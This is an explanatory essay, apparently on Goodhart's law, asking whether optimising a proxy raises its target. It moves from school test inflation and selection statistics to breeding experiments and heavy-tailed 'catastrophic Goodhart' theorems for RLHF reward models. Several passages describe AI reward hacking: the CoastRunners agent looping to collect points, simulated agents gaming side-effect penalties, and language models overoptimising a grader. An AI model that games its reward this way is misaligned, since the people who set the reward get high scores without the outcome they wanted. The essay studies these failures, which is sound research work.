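# Does optimising a proxy measure also select for its target?

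## Proxies, targets and what counts as success

A proxy measure is a quantity that stands in for another quantity that is harder to observe. For example, schools can't directly observe how much a pupil has learned, so they set a test and use the score as a substitute. This works reasonably well when little depends on the result, because pupils who know more tend to score higher. But if scores rise after a government starts to reward or punish schools by them, we can't tell from the scores alone whether pupils are also learning more.

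The social scientist Donald Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, thought that achievement tests could be "valuable indicators" under normal teaching but lose this value once scores become the goal. The education historian Diane Ravitch (2012), in *What Is Campbell's Law*, quotes the passage and attributes cheating and a narrowed curriculum to the same effect. American evidence supports part of this. In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, the economist Brian Jacob compared state exams with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which has low stakes for schools. He found considerable "test score inflation" in several states, meaning that scores grew faster on the high-stakes exams. In Chicago, maths achievement rose by 0.30 standard deviations (12 percentile points) between 1993 and 2000. ASCD's *Better Tests Don't Guarantee Better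 Instruction* cites Chicago while arguing that such gains do not appear to carry over to tests with lower stakes.

Inflation in this sense, though, is a difference between results on two tests. Pupils have probably learned something if the state score rises by ten points and the national score by four, but probably nothing extra if the national score does not move. The national test is itself a proxy for learning, although schools have less reason to game it. So even good evidence of inflation leaves open the main question of what happens to the thing people want when they, or machines acting for them, optimise hard for what they can measure.

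### Target, proxy and pressure

The *target* (V) is what somebody wants, here learning. The *proxy* (U) is the measure they optimise in its place, here the score. Developers of language models also use a proxy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that they cannot train a model directly on what they want from it, so they train it on a reward that they assemble from human annotations, labels from other AI systems or automatic checks.

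*Selection pressure* is how strongly a process favours high values of U. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) uses the simplest version, in which somebody picks a threshold c and keeps only the cases with U ≥ c. A university that admits the top 100 of 1,000 applicants by exam score rejects 90 per cent of them. If it admits only the top ten, c is higher and it rejects 99 per cent. Evidence that U tracks V often comes from conditions in which nothing favoured high values of U, and the relationship may not hold once something does. The handbook chapter *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026) says that, in schools, evidence of a test's validity from low-stakes conditions is inadequate once officials use the scores for accountability.

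A threshold selects among existing candidates without changing them. The university's cutoff determines which applicants it admits but doesn't affect what they know. However high c is set, the students all come from the original 1,000 applicants, so V cannot fall outside the range already found among them.

Training is different because it changes a single system little by little. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, answers are scored by a *grader*, typically a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the process, the model writes answers, the grader scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. The updated model then writes the answers for the next round.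 More updates or a weaker penalty put more pressure on the model to score well. As that pressure increases, the model's answers change, and the grader may end up scoring kinds of answer that were rare in its own training data.

An agent can also search for a high score itself. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) retells the example of the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which an agent that earned points at checkpoints learned to loop endlessly and collect them without finishing the race. A designer who only picked the highest-scoring of a few hundred honest attempts to finish would never have seen this behaviour. In this case, the optimisation pressure depends on how capable the agent's search is, and the designer may not know in advance what it will find.

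### Down from what?

"The target went down" is an incomplete statement without a *baseline*, the value to compare the outcome with. Three obvious baselines are the value of V at the start, the best value anyone could have achieved, and the value V would have had without any optimisation. For a fixed pool of applicants, the starting value and the no-optimisation value both equal the pool's average, but they differ once the world changes on its own.

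Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, describe a toy world where this can be quantified. The state of the world is a position on a 48-by-48 grid. The designer likes one square best and another least, and each step earns a reward of at most 1, which is high near the best square and low near the worst. Past human effort has already brought the position fairly close to the best square. If nobody deploys an AI agent, people keep moving it closer, with an 80 per cent chance of a move at each step. V is the sum of all future rewards, with each step counting nine tenths as much as the one before.

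If this world is frozen at its start, V averages about 4.1. If it is left to the people, V comes to about 7.8. No agent can achieve more than 10, the total from a reward of 1 at every step. Suppose an agent with a flawed proxy is deployed and V comes to 6. That is 1.9 higher than in the frozen world, but 1.8 lower than it would have been without the agent. The best achievable value lies between 7.8 and 10, so the agent falls short of it by between 1.8 and 4.

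Marklund and colleagues take the no-agent value as the line between benefit and harm. That seems right for deciding whether to deploy an agent. Shortfall from the optimum is a poor guide, since an agent can be far from optimal and still well worth having. Much of the theory nevertheless measures this shortfall, called "regret", so a theorem that optimising some proxy leads to high regret may apply to a useful agent.

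The no-agent line shows whether an agent made things better or worse, but not whether the change was large or small. Even a robot that knocks over a vase ends up below it. To provide a scale, Marklund and colleagues add another reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. In the grid that value is 0, so the agent that reached 6 has undone about 23 per cent of what human activity was worth.

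Baselines built into an agent also affect its behaviour. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) penalised simulated agents for changing their surroundings relative to a baseline. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it, because the meal would have counted as a change. When the baseline was what would have happened had the agent done nothing, an agent took a vase off a belt, collected its reward for saving it, and then put it back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

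Research on *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on the proxy and badly on the target, sometimes uses another comparison. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a proxy that correlates with the target is hackable if the behaviour that maximises it does worse on the target than a chosen reference behaviour. The comparison is again with the starting value if the reference is the system before training. If the reference is already very good, a system can do worse than it without doing harm.

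### The possible answers

Once a baseline is set, the possible outcomes can be ranked from best to worst. In the best case, V rises in step with U, and pupils' knowledge grows as much as their scores suggest. In the second, V rises by less than U because part of the gain is luck or exam technique. In the third, V doesn't change, as when a teacher alters the marks. In the fourth, V falls as an unintended side effect, as when a school takes hours from history and science to drill for the maths paper and pupils end up knowing less overall. In the worst case, someone deliberately lowers V while keeping U high.

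Deliberate harm and side effects can produce the same value of V at a given time, but they should be distinguished. An optimiser that aims to lower V will keep looking for ways to do so, while one that is indifferent to V will lower it only where that increases U.

A single proxy can also move along this scale as the pressure grows. *Overoptimisation* is pressure beyond the point at which V stops rising and starts to fall. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this pattern in language models, where the grader's score may keep rising while people's true preference for the answers declines. It also describes a milder pattern, in which that preference only levels off.

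### Goodhart's law

Trouble with proxies is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply (U) to control inflation (V). Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" with only limited empirical observation behind it.

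The best-known wording is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern uses "target" in its everyday sense of a number people aim at, so it refers to U, not V.

Neither sentence implies that V must fall. Goodhart's is about a statistical relationship and Strathern's is about the usefulness of a measure, and both can deteriorate while V rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this the *benign* case in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. As selection becomes stricter, the correlation between U and V among the selected items shrinks towards zero, but V keeps rising towards its maximum.

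The terms "weak" and "strong" Goodhart's law also need care. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which overoptimising the proxy is useless for the target, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. In the later formal version by Majka and El-Mhamdi, V heads for its minimum in the strong case, but the weak case requires only that the average V stays below some level short of its maximum. This weak case includes both a target that has risen a long way and levelled off and one that has lost half its value, so the label alone is not enough to judge whether using the proxy was a mistake.

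Success can also be judged against expectations. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* counts it as a failure when V changes less than its past relationship with U would have led people to expect, which can happen while V improves. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding that the gap between proxy and true quality widens with pressure, whatever the optimiser intends. A widening gap rules out only the top answer on the scale.

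The same paper still relies on the classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, who sort the ways in which the link between U and V can break into four mechanisms:

- *Regressional*: whoever selects on an imperfect proxy also selects for the error in it.
- *Extremal*: extreme values of the proxy occur in conditions unlike those in which people observed its link with the target.
- *Causal*: the optimiser's own intervention changes what connects the proxy to the target.
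- *Adversarial*: another agent with different goals exploits the proxy or the incentives attached to it.

These are causes, and they do not correspond to particular answers on the scale. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of the regressional mechanism, the proxy is the target, V, plus normally distributed noise, and strict selection still leaves V higher on average than no selection. Their example of the causal mechanism is a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills, which weakens the correlation between scores on two tests. They point out that the weaker correlation does not by itself imply a worse overall outcome than without the training, though the outcome may be worse, and that pushing further on the scores can be counterproductive.

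Their "adversarial" category includes anyone whose goals differ from those of the person who chose the proxy, not only people who want the opposite outcome. One example is a possibly legendary episode in colonial India. The British authorities offered a bounty for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more cobras than before. The breeders wanted the bounty and had no stake in how many cobras were at large.

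## How selecting on a proxy moves a correlated target

The university in the earlier example admits the top ten of 1,000 applicants by exam score (U), hoping for students who know the subject well (V). Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. If scores and knowledge have a correlation of 0.6 among the applicants, the exam is a decent measure of knowledge, but a good deal of luck affects the scores. The ten students will then know, on average, about 1.6 standard deviations more than the average applicant, a level that only about one applicant in 18 reaches. A standard deviation is the usual unit of spread, and in a normal, bell-shaped distribution about two thirds of cases lie within one standard deviation of the average.

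### The regression formula

To see where the 1.6 comes from, let u and v be an applicant's score and knowledge, each counted in standard deviations above the average, and let r be their correlation. If U and V are jointly normal, then

v = r·u + √(1 − r²)·e

where e is everything about knowledge that the score misses. It has an average of zero, a standard deviation of one, and no relationship with u. Now pick applicants by any rule that depends only on u. Since e is unrelated to u, it still averages zero among the people picked, which leaves

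average v = r × average u.

So the expected gain in the target is the correlation times the gain in the proxy, both in standard deviations.

The gain in the proxy depends only on how strict the selection is. Geneticists call this gain the selection intensity, i. For a cutoff on a normal distribution, it equals the height of the bell curve at the cutoff divided by the fraction kept. *Short-Term Selection Response* (Walsh, 2023) lists the values in the second column below. Multiplying them by r gives the other two columns.

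| Share kept | Gain in proxy | Gain in target, r = 0.6 | Gain in target, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 1.76 | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.5% | 2.89 | 1.74 | 0.87 |

Returns diminish quickly as the cutoff gets stricter, but they never become negative. Going from the top 1 per cent to the top 0.5 per cent rejects half of the remaining candidates and adds only 0.14 standard deviations to the target. Even keeping one candidate in a million raises the proxy by only 4.95 standard deviations and the target by 2.97.

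A university that could observe knowledge directly would gain 2.67 standard deviations from the same ten places, so selecting by exam achieves 60 per cent of the best possible gain. Brogden (1949), in *A new coefficient*, states more generally that the correlation is a direct index of selective efficiency if the average of V is a linear function of U and the two distributions have similar shapes. People often square the correlation instead and say that such an exam "explains" 36 per cent of the variation in knowledge, which understates how well the exam works for selection.

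A useful proxy can also look useless after selection, because its correlation with the target is weaker among those selected, as in the benign case of Goodhart's law. Within the top 1 per cent of applicants, the correlation is only about 0.23. Someone who studied only the admitted students might conclude that the exam hardly matters, although selection by the exam is the reason they know so much more than the average applicant.

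Most of this holds without a normal distribution. The exact factor r requires only that the average V at a given U be a linear function of U. Even if the relationship is curved, as long as that average rises with U, the candidates above any cutoff have a higher average V than those below it, and a stricter cutoff gives a higher average V than a looser one.

### Why the winner disappoints

The top scorer is still unlikely to be the best candidate. Among 1,000 applicants, the highest score will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. If the correlation between score and knowledge is r = 0.6, the top scorer's expected knowledge is about 1.9 standard deviations above average, and roughly 26 other applicants will typically know more. The top scorer has less than a one in ten chance of being the most knowledgeable applicant.

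High scores also overstate knowledge. Suppose a score is the sum of knowledge and independent luck, measured in points, with standard deviations of 6 and 8 respectively. Scores then have a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.6 with knowledge. The top 1 per cent score about 27 points above average, but only about 10 of those points come from knowledge and the other 17 from luck. Those 10 points are still about 1.6 standard deviations of knowledge, so selecting on the score produces a large real gain in knowledge despite the large overstatement.

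Decision analysts call this overstatement the *optimiser's curse*, after *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). In that paper's simplest illustration, somebody chooses among three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, and has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. This shortfall, or disappointment, grows with the number of options. *What causes post-decision disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) puts it at 0.56 standard deviations for two options and 1.74 for fifteen. The paper also proves that, whatever the distributions, unbiased estimates lead to disappointment on average whenever there is some chance of picking the wrong option.

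Equal options are the worst case, because there the choice can pick up nothing except error. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* that paper, give figures for three options whose true values lie further and further apart. When neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the error, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the chance of picking the best is 73 per cent. At a spacing of two, the figures are 0.21 and 92 per cent. (The original paper had 0.22 and 0.05 for the disappointment, because of a mistake in the simulation. So the curse fades more slowly than readers of the first version would have thought.)

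The effect can be expensive. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö studied 5,610 decisions about transport projects between 2000 and 2014, in which costs exceeded estimates by a total of $2.77 billion. Their model attributes only about 24 per cent of the overrun to systematic bias from optimism and deliberate lowballing, the usual explanations, and the rest to choosing the projects that looked best. This split is a model's estimate, since nobody learns what the rejected projects would have cost, but it suggests that penalising optimistic forecasters would leave much of the overrun in place.

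Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, pulling harder when the estimate is less reliable. In the exam example, this means multiplying every score's distance from the average by 0.36. The ranking stays the same, so the university admits the same people but expects less of them.

When some estimates are noisier than others, correcting for the noise can change the choice. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box contains 50 coins and is labelled accurately. The other nine contain 45 coins each, but their labels can be wrong by up to 20 in either direction, and in the commenter's random draw they ranged from 36 to 60. The box marked 60 holds 45 coins, slightly fewer than the 45.5 average for a random pick. The straight-line relationship fails here because the highest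 labels belong to the least reliable boxes. Someone who allowed for the noise would take the box marked 50.

### The Price equation

The regression formula describes one round of selection from a pool that stays as it is. Evolutionary biologists use a more general piece of bookkeeping, the Price equation, which also allows for change in the things selected. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives it from the definition of an average. With the target in the place of Frank's general trait, it is

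change in average V = Cov(w, V) + E(w·ΔV).

Here w is a candidate's relative success, which is its share of the population afterwards divided by its share before. Its average is always 1. Cov(w, V) is the covariance between success and the target, which is positive if candidates with high V tend to gain share. ΔV is the change in a candidate's own V, and E is the average over the original population. The first term is therefore the effect of candidates gaining or losing share, and the second is the effect of the candidates themselves changing.

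Suppose four applicants have knowledge scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, an average of 5. Selection by an imperfect exam keeps the applicants with 4 and 8. Their shares of the group double, so w is 2 for each of them and 0 for the other two. The average rises to 6, so the first term is +1. If the two then relax and each forget 2 points, the second term is −2. The average ends at 4, below where it started, even though selection raised it.

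The equation is true by definition, so it predicts nothing without further assumptions. If selection depends only on U, and the average of V follows a straight line in U, then Cov(w, V) equals the slope of that line times Cov(w, U), which is the gain in the proxy. If individuals don't change, the second term is zero and the equation reduces to the regression formula in original units.

### Breeding for one trait and getting another

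Breeders have tested this kind of reasoning for decades, often with an unselected control population alongside. Their complication is inheritance. An animal passes on only part of what makes it exceptional, and the part it passes on is its *breeding value*. The *heritability* of a trait, h², is the share of its variation that comes from differences in breeding value. In Walsh's notes the response to one generation of selection is

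response = i × accuracy × spread of breeding values

where accuracy is the correlation between whatever the breeder measures and the breeding value for the trait of interest. The breeder need not measure that trait at all. If the measure is another trait, U, accuracy becomes the square root of U's heritability times the *genetic correlation*, the correlation between the breeding values for U and for V. This gives the formula for a correlated response:

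response in V = i × h(U) × genetic correlation × spread of breeding values for V.

Every factor except the genetic correlation is positive, so the genetic correlation alone determines whether V goes up or down.

Repeated selection can move a trait much further than a single cut. Walsh gives an example in which a breeder keeps the top 5 per cent each generation and heritability is 0.25. The trait moves by half a standard deviation per generation, and so by five standard deviations after ten. Almost no animal in the original population would have been that extreme. Unlike a single cut, breeding can go beyond the original pool, because each generation supplies new combinations of genes to select from.

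In *Genetic response and metabolic adaptation to partial-record selection for egg production*, Semida, Emam and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which selecting on a proxy raised the target, the number of eggs a hen lays in a year. Counting eggs for a whole year is slow and costly, so they selected on the first 90 days of laying. The experiment ran for four generations with 2,880 hens of an Egyptian strain, divided into a line selected for the number of early eggs, another for early egg weight, and a control line that bred at random. In the selected lines, they kept roughly the best 15 per cent of females and 10 per cent of males. Hens in the egg-number line laid about 142 eggs over the full year, against 96 in the control line.

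That gap of 46 eggs probably overstates the gain from selection. The control hens laid poorly in the later generations, which Semida and colleagues attribute partly to management differences and random genetic drift. They estimate the genetic gain itself at about 15 eggs a year, which is still substantial. The genetic correlation between early and full-year egg number was 0.78, and the two traits had nearly the same heritability (0.22 and 0.21). By the formula, selecting on 90 days of records should therefore achieve about 80 per cent of the gain per generation that selecting on a full year of records would, and breeders could select sooner.

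Selecting dairy cattle for milk yield lowered their fertility. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* reports on two lines of Holstein cows that the University of Minnesota set up in 1964 and kept under the same management for 40 years. Breeders continuously selected one line for milk yield and left the other unselected. In the selected cows, yield rose and fertility fell, both almost in a straight line. Neither changed in the unselected cows, so feeding, housing and climate can't explain the difference. Average yield in the national herd also rose, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms a year, and by 2004 a cow took about 30 days longer to conceive than in 1964.

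Breeders who selected cows for milk yield unintentionally made them less fertile. Given a negative genetic correlation between the two traits, the formula predicts that fertility falls in proportion to the selection pressure on yield. Weaker selection would have slowed this decline only by also slowing the gain in milk. A breeder who wants both high yield and fertility has to include fertility in the measure.

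Selecting on a proxy can fail to move the target even when the proxy is a direct component of the target rather than just correlated with it. In rabbits, the number of eggs a doe releases limits the size of her litter, and breeders expected that selecting on egg number would enlarge litters faster than selecting on litter size itself. According to the summary in *Ovarian Transcriptomic Analysis Reveals Differential Expression Genes Associated with Cell Death Process*, after ten generations the selected does released about two more eggs than the controls, but prenatal survival had dropped by 12 per cent and litters were no larger. Similar experiments with pigs had much the same result.

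### Correlation does not pass along a chain

Often nobody has measured the correlation between U and V, so people infer it from a chain of other correlations. For example, a short test agrees well with a long exam, and the long exam agrees well with how much pupils know years later. The short test may still not track lasting knowledge.

Call the middle quantity A, and suppose that U correlates with A at 0.7 and A with V at 0.7. *When is correlation transitive* contains a short proof of what follows. With everything in standard deviations, split U and V into the part that A accounts for and a remainder:

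u = 0.7·a + 0.71·(remainder of U)
v = 0.7·a + 0.71·(remainder of V)

The correlation between U and V is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 from the shared part, plus 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.51 times the correlation between the two remainders. The two given correlations do not restrict how the remainders correlate with each other. If the remainders match perfectly, U and V correlate at 1. If they are exact opposites, U and V correlate at 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02.

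As an example of the bad case, suppose A is hours of study and both remainders reflect cramming, which raises the test score and reduces what pupils retain by the same amount. Hours then predict both the score and lasting knowledge well, yet the top 1 per cent of pupils by score would average about 0.05 standard deviations below the mean in lasting knowledge.

For any two links a and b, the correlation between the ends lies between ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). If both links are positive, the lower limit is above zero exactly when a²b² is larger than (1 − a²)(1 − b²). Multiplying out the brackets reduces this to

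a² + b² > 1,

which is the sufficient condition that R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* also gives. Two links of 0.7 just miss it, with squares that sum to 0.98. Links of 0.8 and 0.7 pass, but guarantee a correlation of only about 0.13. To guarantee 0.5 from two equal links, each would have to be at least 0.87, which is a lot to ask of most measures of people. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, work out such ranges for the situation where this matters most, in which the two links come from different studies and nobody has observed U and V together.

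In hens, total egg mass over 90 days had a genetic correlation of 0.71 with the number of eggs and 0.30 with their weight. Positive correlations are expected, since more eggs and heavier eggs both add to the total. But Semida and colleagues found that number and weight were negatively correlated with each other. In the line selected for number, the estimated genetic change in egg weight was negative, though not statistically significant.

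These limits are worst cases. If the remainders are uncorrelated, the correlation between the ends is the product ab, and *When is correlation transitive* proves that this is also the average over all possible arrangements of three variables with those two links. Two links of 0.7 therefore suggest a correlation of about 0.49, at which selecting the top 1 per cent on the proxy would still raise the target by an average of 1.3 standard deviations. The product is a reasonable guess when nothing else is known, but it shrinks quickly, and two links of 0.3 suggest only 0.09. Knowing what drives the remainders is more informative than either number, and so is measuring U against V directly, even in a small sample.

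### A straight line and a fixed pool

The regression formula works only if the relationship between U and V holds among the selected candidates, where people know least about it. In a sample of 1,000, only about ten cases lie in the top 1 per cent, so a correlation of 0.6 mostly reflects the middle of the range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, so that a relationship between measured wind and damage learned on ordinary days fails in a storm. They also point out that a simple formula can fit the observed range well because the terms it omits are small there, but those terms may dominate further out. The regression formula can also fail when errors are not normally distributed, if very large errors are common enough to fill the top ranks.

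Breeding experiments give some evidence that correlations between traits can last under selection. *Eleven generations of selection for the duration of fertility* describes a flock of ducks for which geneticists estimated the correlations once, in the starting population. After eleven generations, a model using those estimates put the response in the selected trait at 4.00, against an observed 4.36. For two correlated traits it gave 4.53 and 2.60, against observed values of 4.45 and 2.79. It was less accurate for a third, giving 1.08 against 1.57. The selected trait had roughly doubled by then, so the original estimates still worked well after the population had changed considerably.

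The other assumption is that the candidates don't change, which makes the second term of the Price equation zero. This may fail for the university's applicants because, unlike the breeder's ducks, they know which trait they are ranked by. If they pay for coaching to raise their exam scores, the 0.6 measured in earlier years may no longer apply to them.

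## When rare large errors dominate selection

Selection from a fixed pool can stop paying off if the proxy occasionally makes very large errors. Write the proxy as the target plus an error,

U = V + X,

and suppose for now that the error X is independent of V. Nobody is gaming the measure, and a high V always helps a candidate to score well. A strict cutoff on U then keeps candidates with a high V, a high X or some of each, and the mix depends on how quickly large errors become rare.

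Let V be standard normal, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If X is also standard normal, V and X are interchangeable, so each makes up half of any score on average. A candidate who scores 10 has an expected V of 5, and one who scores 20 has an expected V of 10.

Now let X follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has far thicker tails. An error of 10 or more turns up about once in 940 draws, whereas a standard normal error that large has a chance of less than one in 10²³. To find the expected V at a score of u, weight each possible value v by how common it is and by how often an error of u − v occurs. The weights are proportional to

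e^(−v²/2) × (1 + (u − v)²/3)^(−2).

The expected V is 0.83 at a score of 2 and peaks at about 1.0 for scores a little above 3. It then falls to 0.83 at a score of 5, 0.41 at 10 and 0.20 at 20. For a high score u, it is roughly 4/u, so it shrinks towards zero, the average V of the whole pool.

Part of the difference arises because this t distribution has a variance of 3 instead of 1. A fairer comparison uses a normal error with a variance of 3 as well, so that both proxies have a correlation of 0.5 with the target.

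| Share kept | Average target, normal error | Average target, t error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 5% | 1.03 | 0.91 |
| 1% | 1.33 | 0.64 |
| 0.1% | 1.68 | 0.29 |

The heavy-tailed proxy is slightly better under mild selection, because most of its errors are small. Someone who tested both proxies on the top half or the top tenth would choose it. Tightening the cutoff from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent would then eliminate two thirds of the gain.

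### Why the tail decides

A high score usually comes from the most likely combination of target value V and error that produces it. When both are normal, each further unit of either is harder to get than the last. A score of 10 is therefore far more likely to combine a V of 5 with an error of 5 than a V of 0 with an error of 10, so the target contributes substantially to high scores. With the t error, an error of 10 is about two thirds as common as an error of 9, while a V of 2 is 4.5 times rarer than a V of 1, so almost all of a very high score is error.

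In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) derive a general rule for targets with a maximum possible value. Let λ be the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls far out in the tail. Selecting candidates with extreme scores multiplies the frequency of each target value v by a factor proportional to e^(λv).

Suppose V is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and half of all answers are right. With normal errors, λ grows without limit, so almost every answer with an extreme score is right. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, λ levels off. If it levels off at 1, the share of right answers among those with extreme scores approaches e/(1 + e), or 73 per cent. With t errors, λ shrinks to zero and that share falls back to one half.

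### The theorems

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove both a bad and a good case for targets that may have no upper limit. In the bad case, the average of V among candidates with U ≥ t returns to its average in the whole pool as t grows. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart". It follows if V and X are independent and

- V has a finite average,
- X is *subexponential*, meaning that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a high level about twice as often as a single error does, and
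- the chance that V exceeds t, multiplied by t^p for some p above 1, becomes negligible next to the chance that X exceeds t.

A distribution has a heavy tail if large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. The second condition is slightly stronger than this. It implies that when a sum of errors is very large, one error usually accounts for nearly all of it.

The proof divides candidates by their V. Those with a moderate V need an error of roughly t to pass. A heavy tail is so flat there that a slightly larger or smaller required error hardly changes the odds, so we learn almost nothing about V from a candidate passing the cutoff. The rest of the proof shows that all other candidates are too rare to matter. A very low V is already rare and requires an even larger error. A fairly high V combined with a fairly high X is unlikely because a single large draw is more probable.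 A V close to t is rarer still by the third condition, which includes the factor t^p because these few candidates would otherwise raise the average.

In the good case, the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, so the chance of exceeding t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of exceeding t as t grows. Normal errors and errors with a fixed maximum both qualify. If V is independent of X, has a finite average and has no upper limit, its average among the selected candidates then grows without limit. For any level c, a candidate with V below c needs an error above t − c to be selected, while a candidate with V above c + 1 can pass with an error one unit smaller. As t grows, the larger error becomes far less likely than the smaller one, so the share of selected candidates with V below c falls towards zero.

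Readers objected to the word "catastrophic", arguing that ending where one began is not a catastrophe and that a developer could take the theorem as proof that the worst case is harmless. Kwa and Thomas replied that they meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model completely losing an old skill while learning a new one. They added that the starting point may be bad. If training meant to align a language model leaves it no better aligned than before, its developer has failed, and a random outcome from a superintelligent system could be an irreversible disaster.

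The objection is right about the theorem. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, an earlier account with the full proof, shows that selection can't push the average V below the pool's average as long as V and X are independent. For any fixed error x, the cutoff keeps candidates with V ≥ t − x, and removing the lowest values can't lower the average. At worst, selection wastes effort by doing no better than no selection. But a strict cutoff can still produce a lower average V than a looser one, as the table shows. The guarantee also no longer holds once the error depends on V.

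### Weak and strong forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call their law weak if the correlation between U and V among the top scorers vanishes, and strong if it becomes negative. For a target spread evenly between 0 and 1, exponential errors give the weak law, with V levelling off and the correlation exactly zero beyond a cutoff. Power-law errors, whose density falls as x^(−β), give the strong law.

The correlation becomes negative because a power-law error that exceeds x does so by x/(β − 2) on average, a margin that grows with x. Take β = 5 and a cutoff of 10. A candidate with V = 1 needs an error of at least 9 to pass, and scores 13 on average if it does. A candidate with V = 0 needs an error of at least 10, and scores 13.3 on average if it passes. Among the candidates that pass, the worse ones therefore tend to have higher scores, and a stricter cutoff favours them.

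V still ends at the pool's average, not its minimum, so this case is only weak by Majka and El-Mhamdi's later definition.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/r² − 1) of candidates as a rule of thumb, where r is the correlation between U and V. At r = 0.9 that is about half the pool, and keeping only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule suits targets with a ceiling and small power-law errors, but it can be much too cautious elsewhere. In the table above, where r is 0.5, no selection would be safe under the rule, yet keeping the top tenth works well. In one of their own examples, both V and X have power-law tails, and V starts to fall only when the share kept is about one in four million. If the target's tail is heavier than the error's, the correlation among top scorers rises to 1.

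### Training with a penalty for leaving the base model

When a model is trained on a grader's scores, the penalty for drifting from the base model is usually the *KL divergence*. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability of producing an output to the base model's, averaged over the new model's outputs.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed. For any reward level and any divergence above zero, some distribution of outputs has an average reward above that level and stays within that divergence. The construction makes very high rewards slightly more frequent. Suppose rewards follow the t distribution from before, so that values above 10,000 occur about once in 10¹² outputs. Raising their frequency to one in 1,000 adds more than 10 to the average reward, with a divergence of only 0.02. Raising the frequency of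 values above a million to one in 100,000 adds at least as much, with a divergence of 0.0003.

This cannot happen with light-tailed rewards. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives an upper bound of σ√(2K) on the gain at divergence K. With the same variance of 3, the gain at a divergence of 0.02 is at most 0.35.

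The result carries over to language models because they build a text one token (a word or fragment) at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. A model can therefore produce any distribution over texts. If V is light-tailed, a tiny divergence from the base model barely changes V, so a model can have an enormous reward and be little or no better than the base model. But if V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises V without limit.

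The theorem for heavy tails shows that such bad models exist, but training may not find one. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence will more likely both grow during training, in which case V could also rise.

An experiment by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, produced the failure by giving a reward artificially heavy tails. They raised a small reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the sign, and trained a language model on the result with a KL penalty. A stronger reward model stood in for the target. The training reward generally kept rising, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. (A different penalty prevented the collapse.)

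Raising scores to a power doesn't change their order, so a cutoff that kept a fixed share of answers would have chosen the same ones either way. Penalised training depends on the numerical scale of the reward as well as the ranking.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The distribution of Starling's scores for random sequences was ambiguous.

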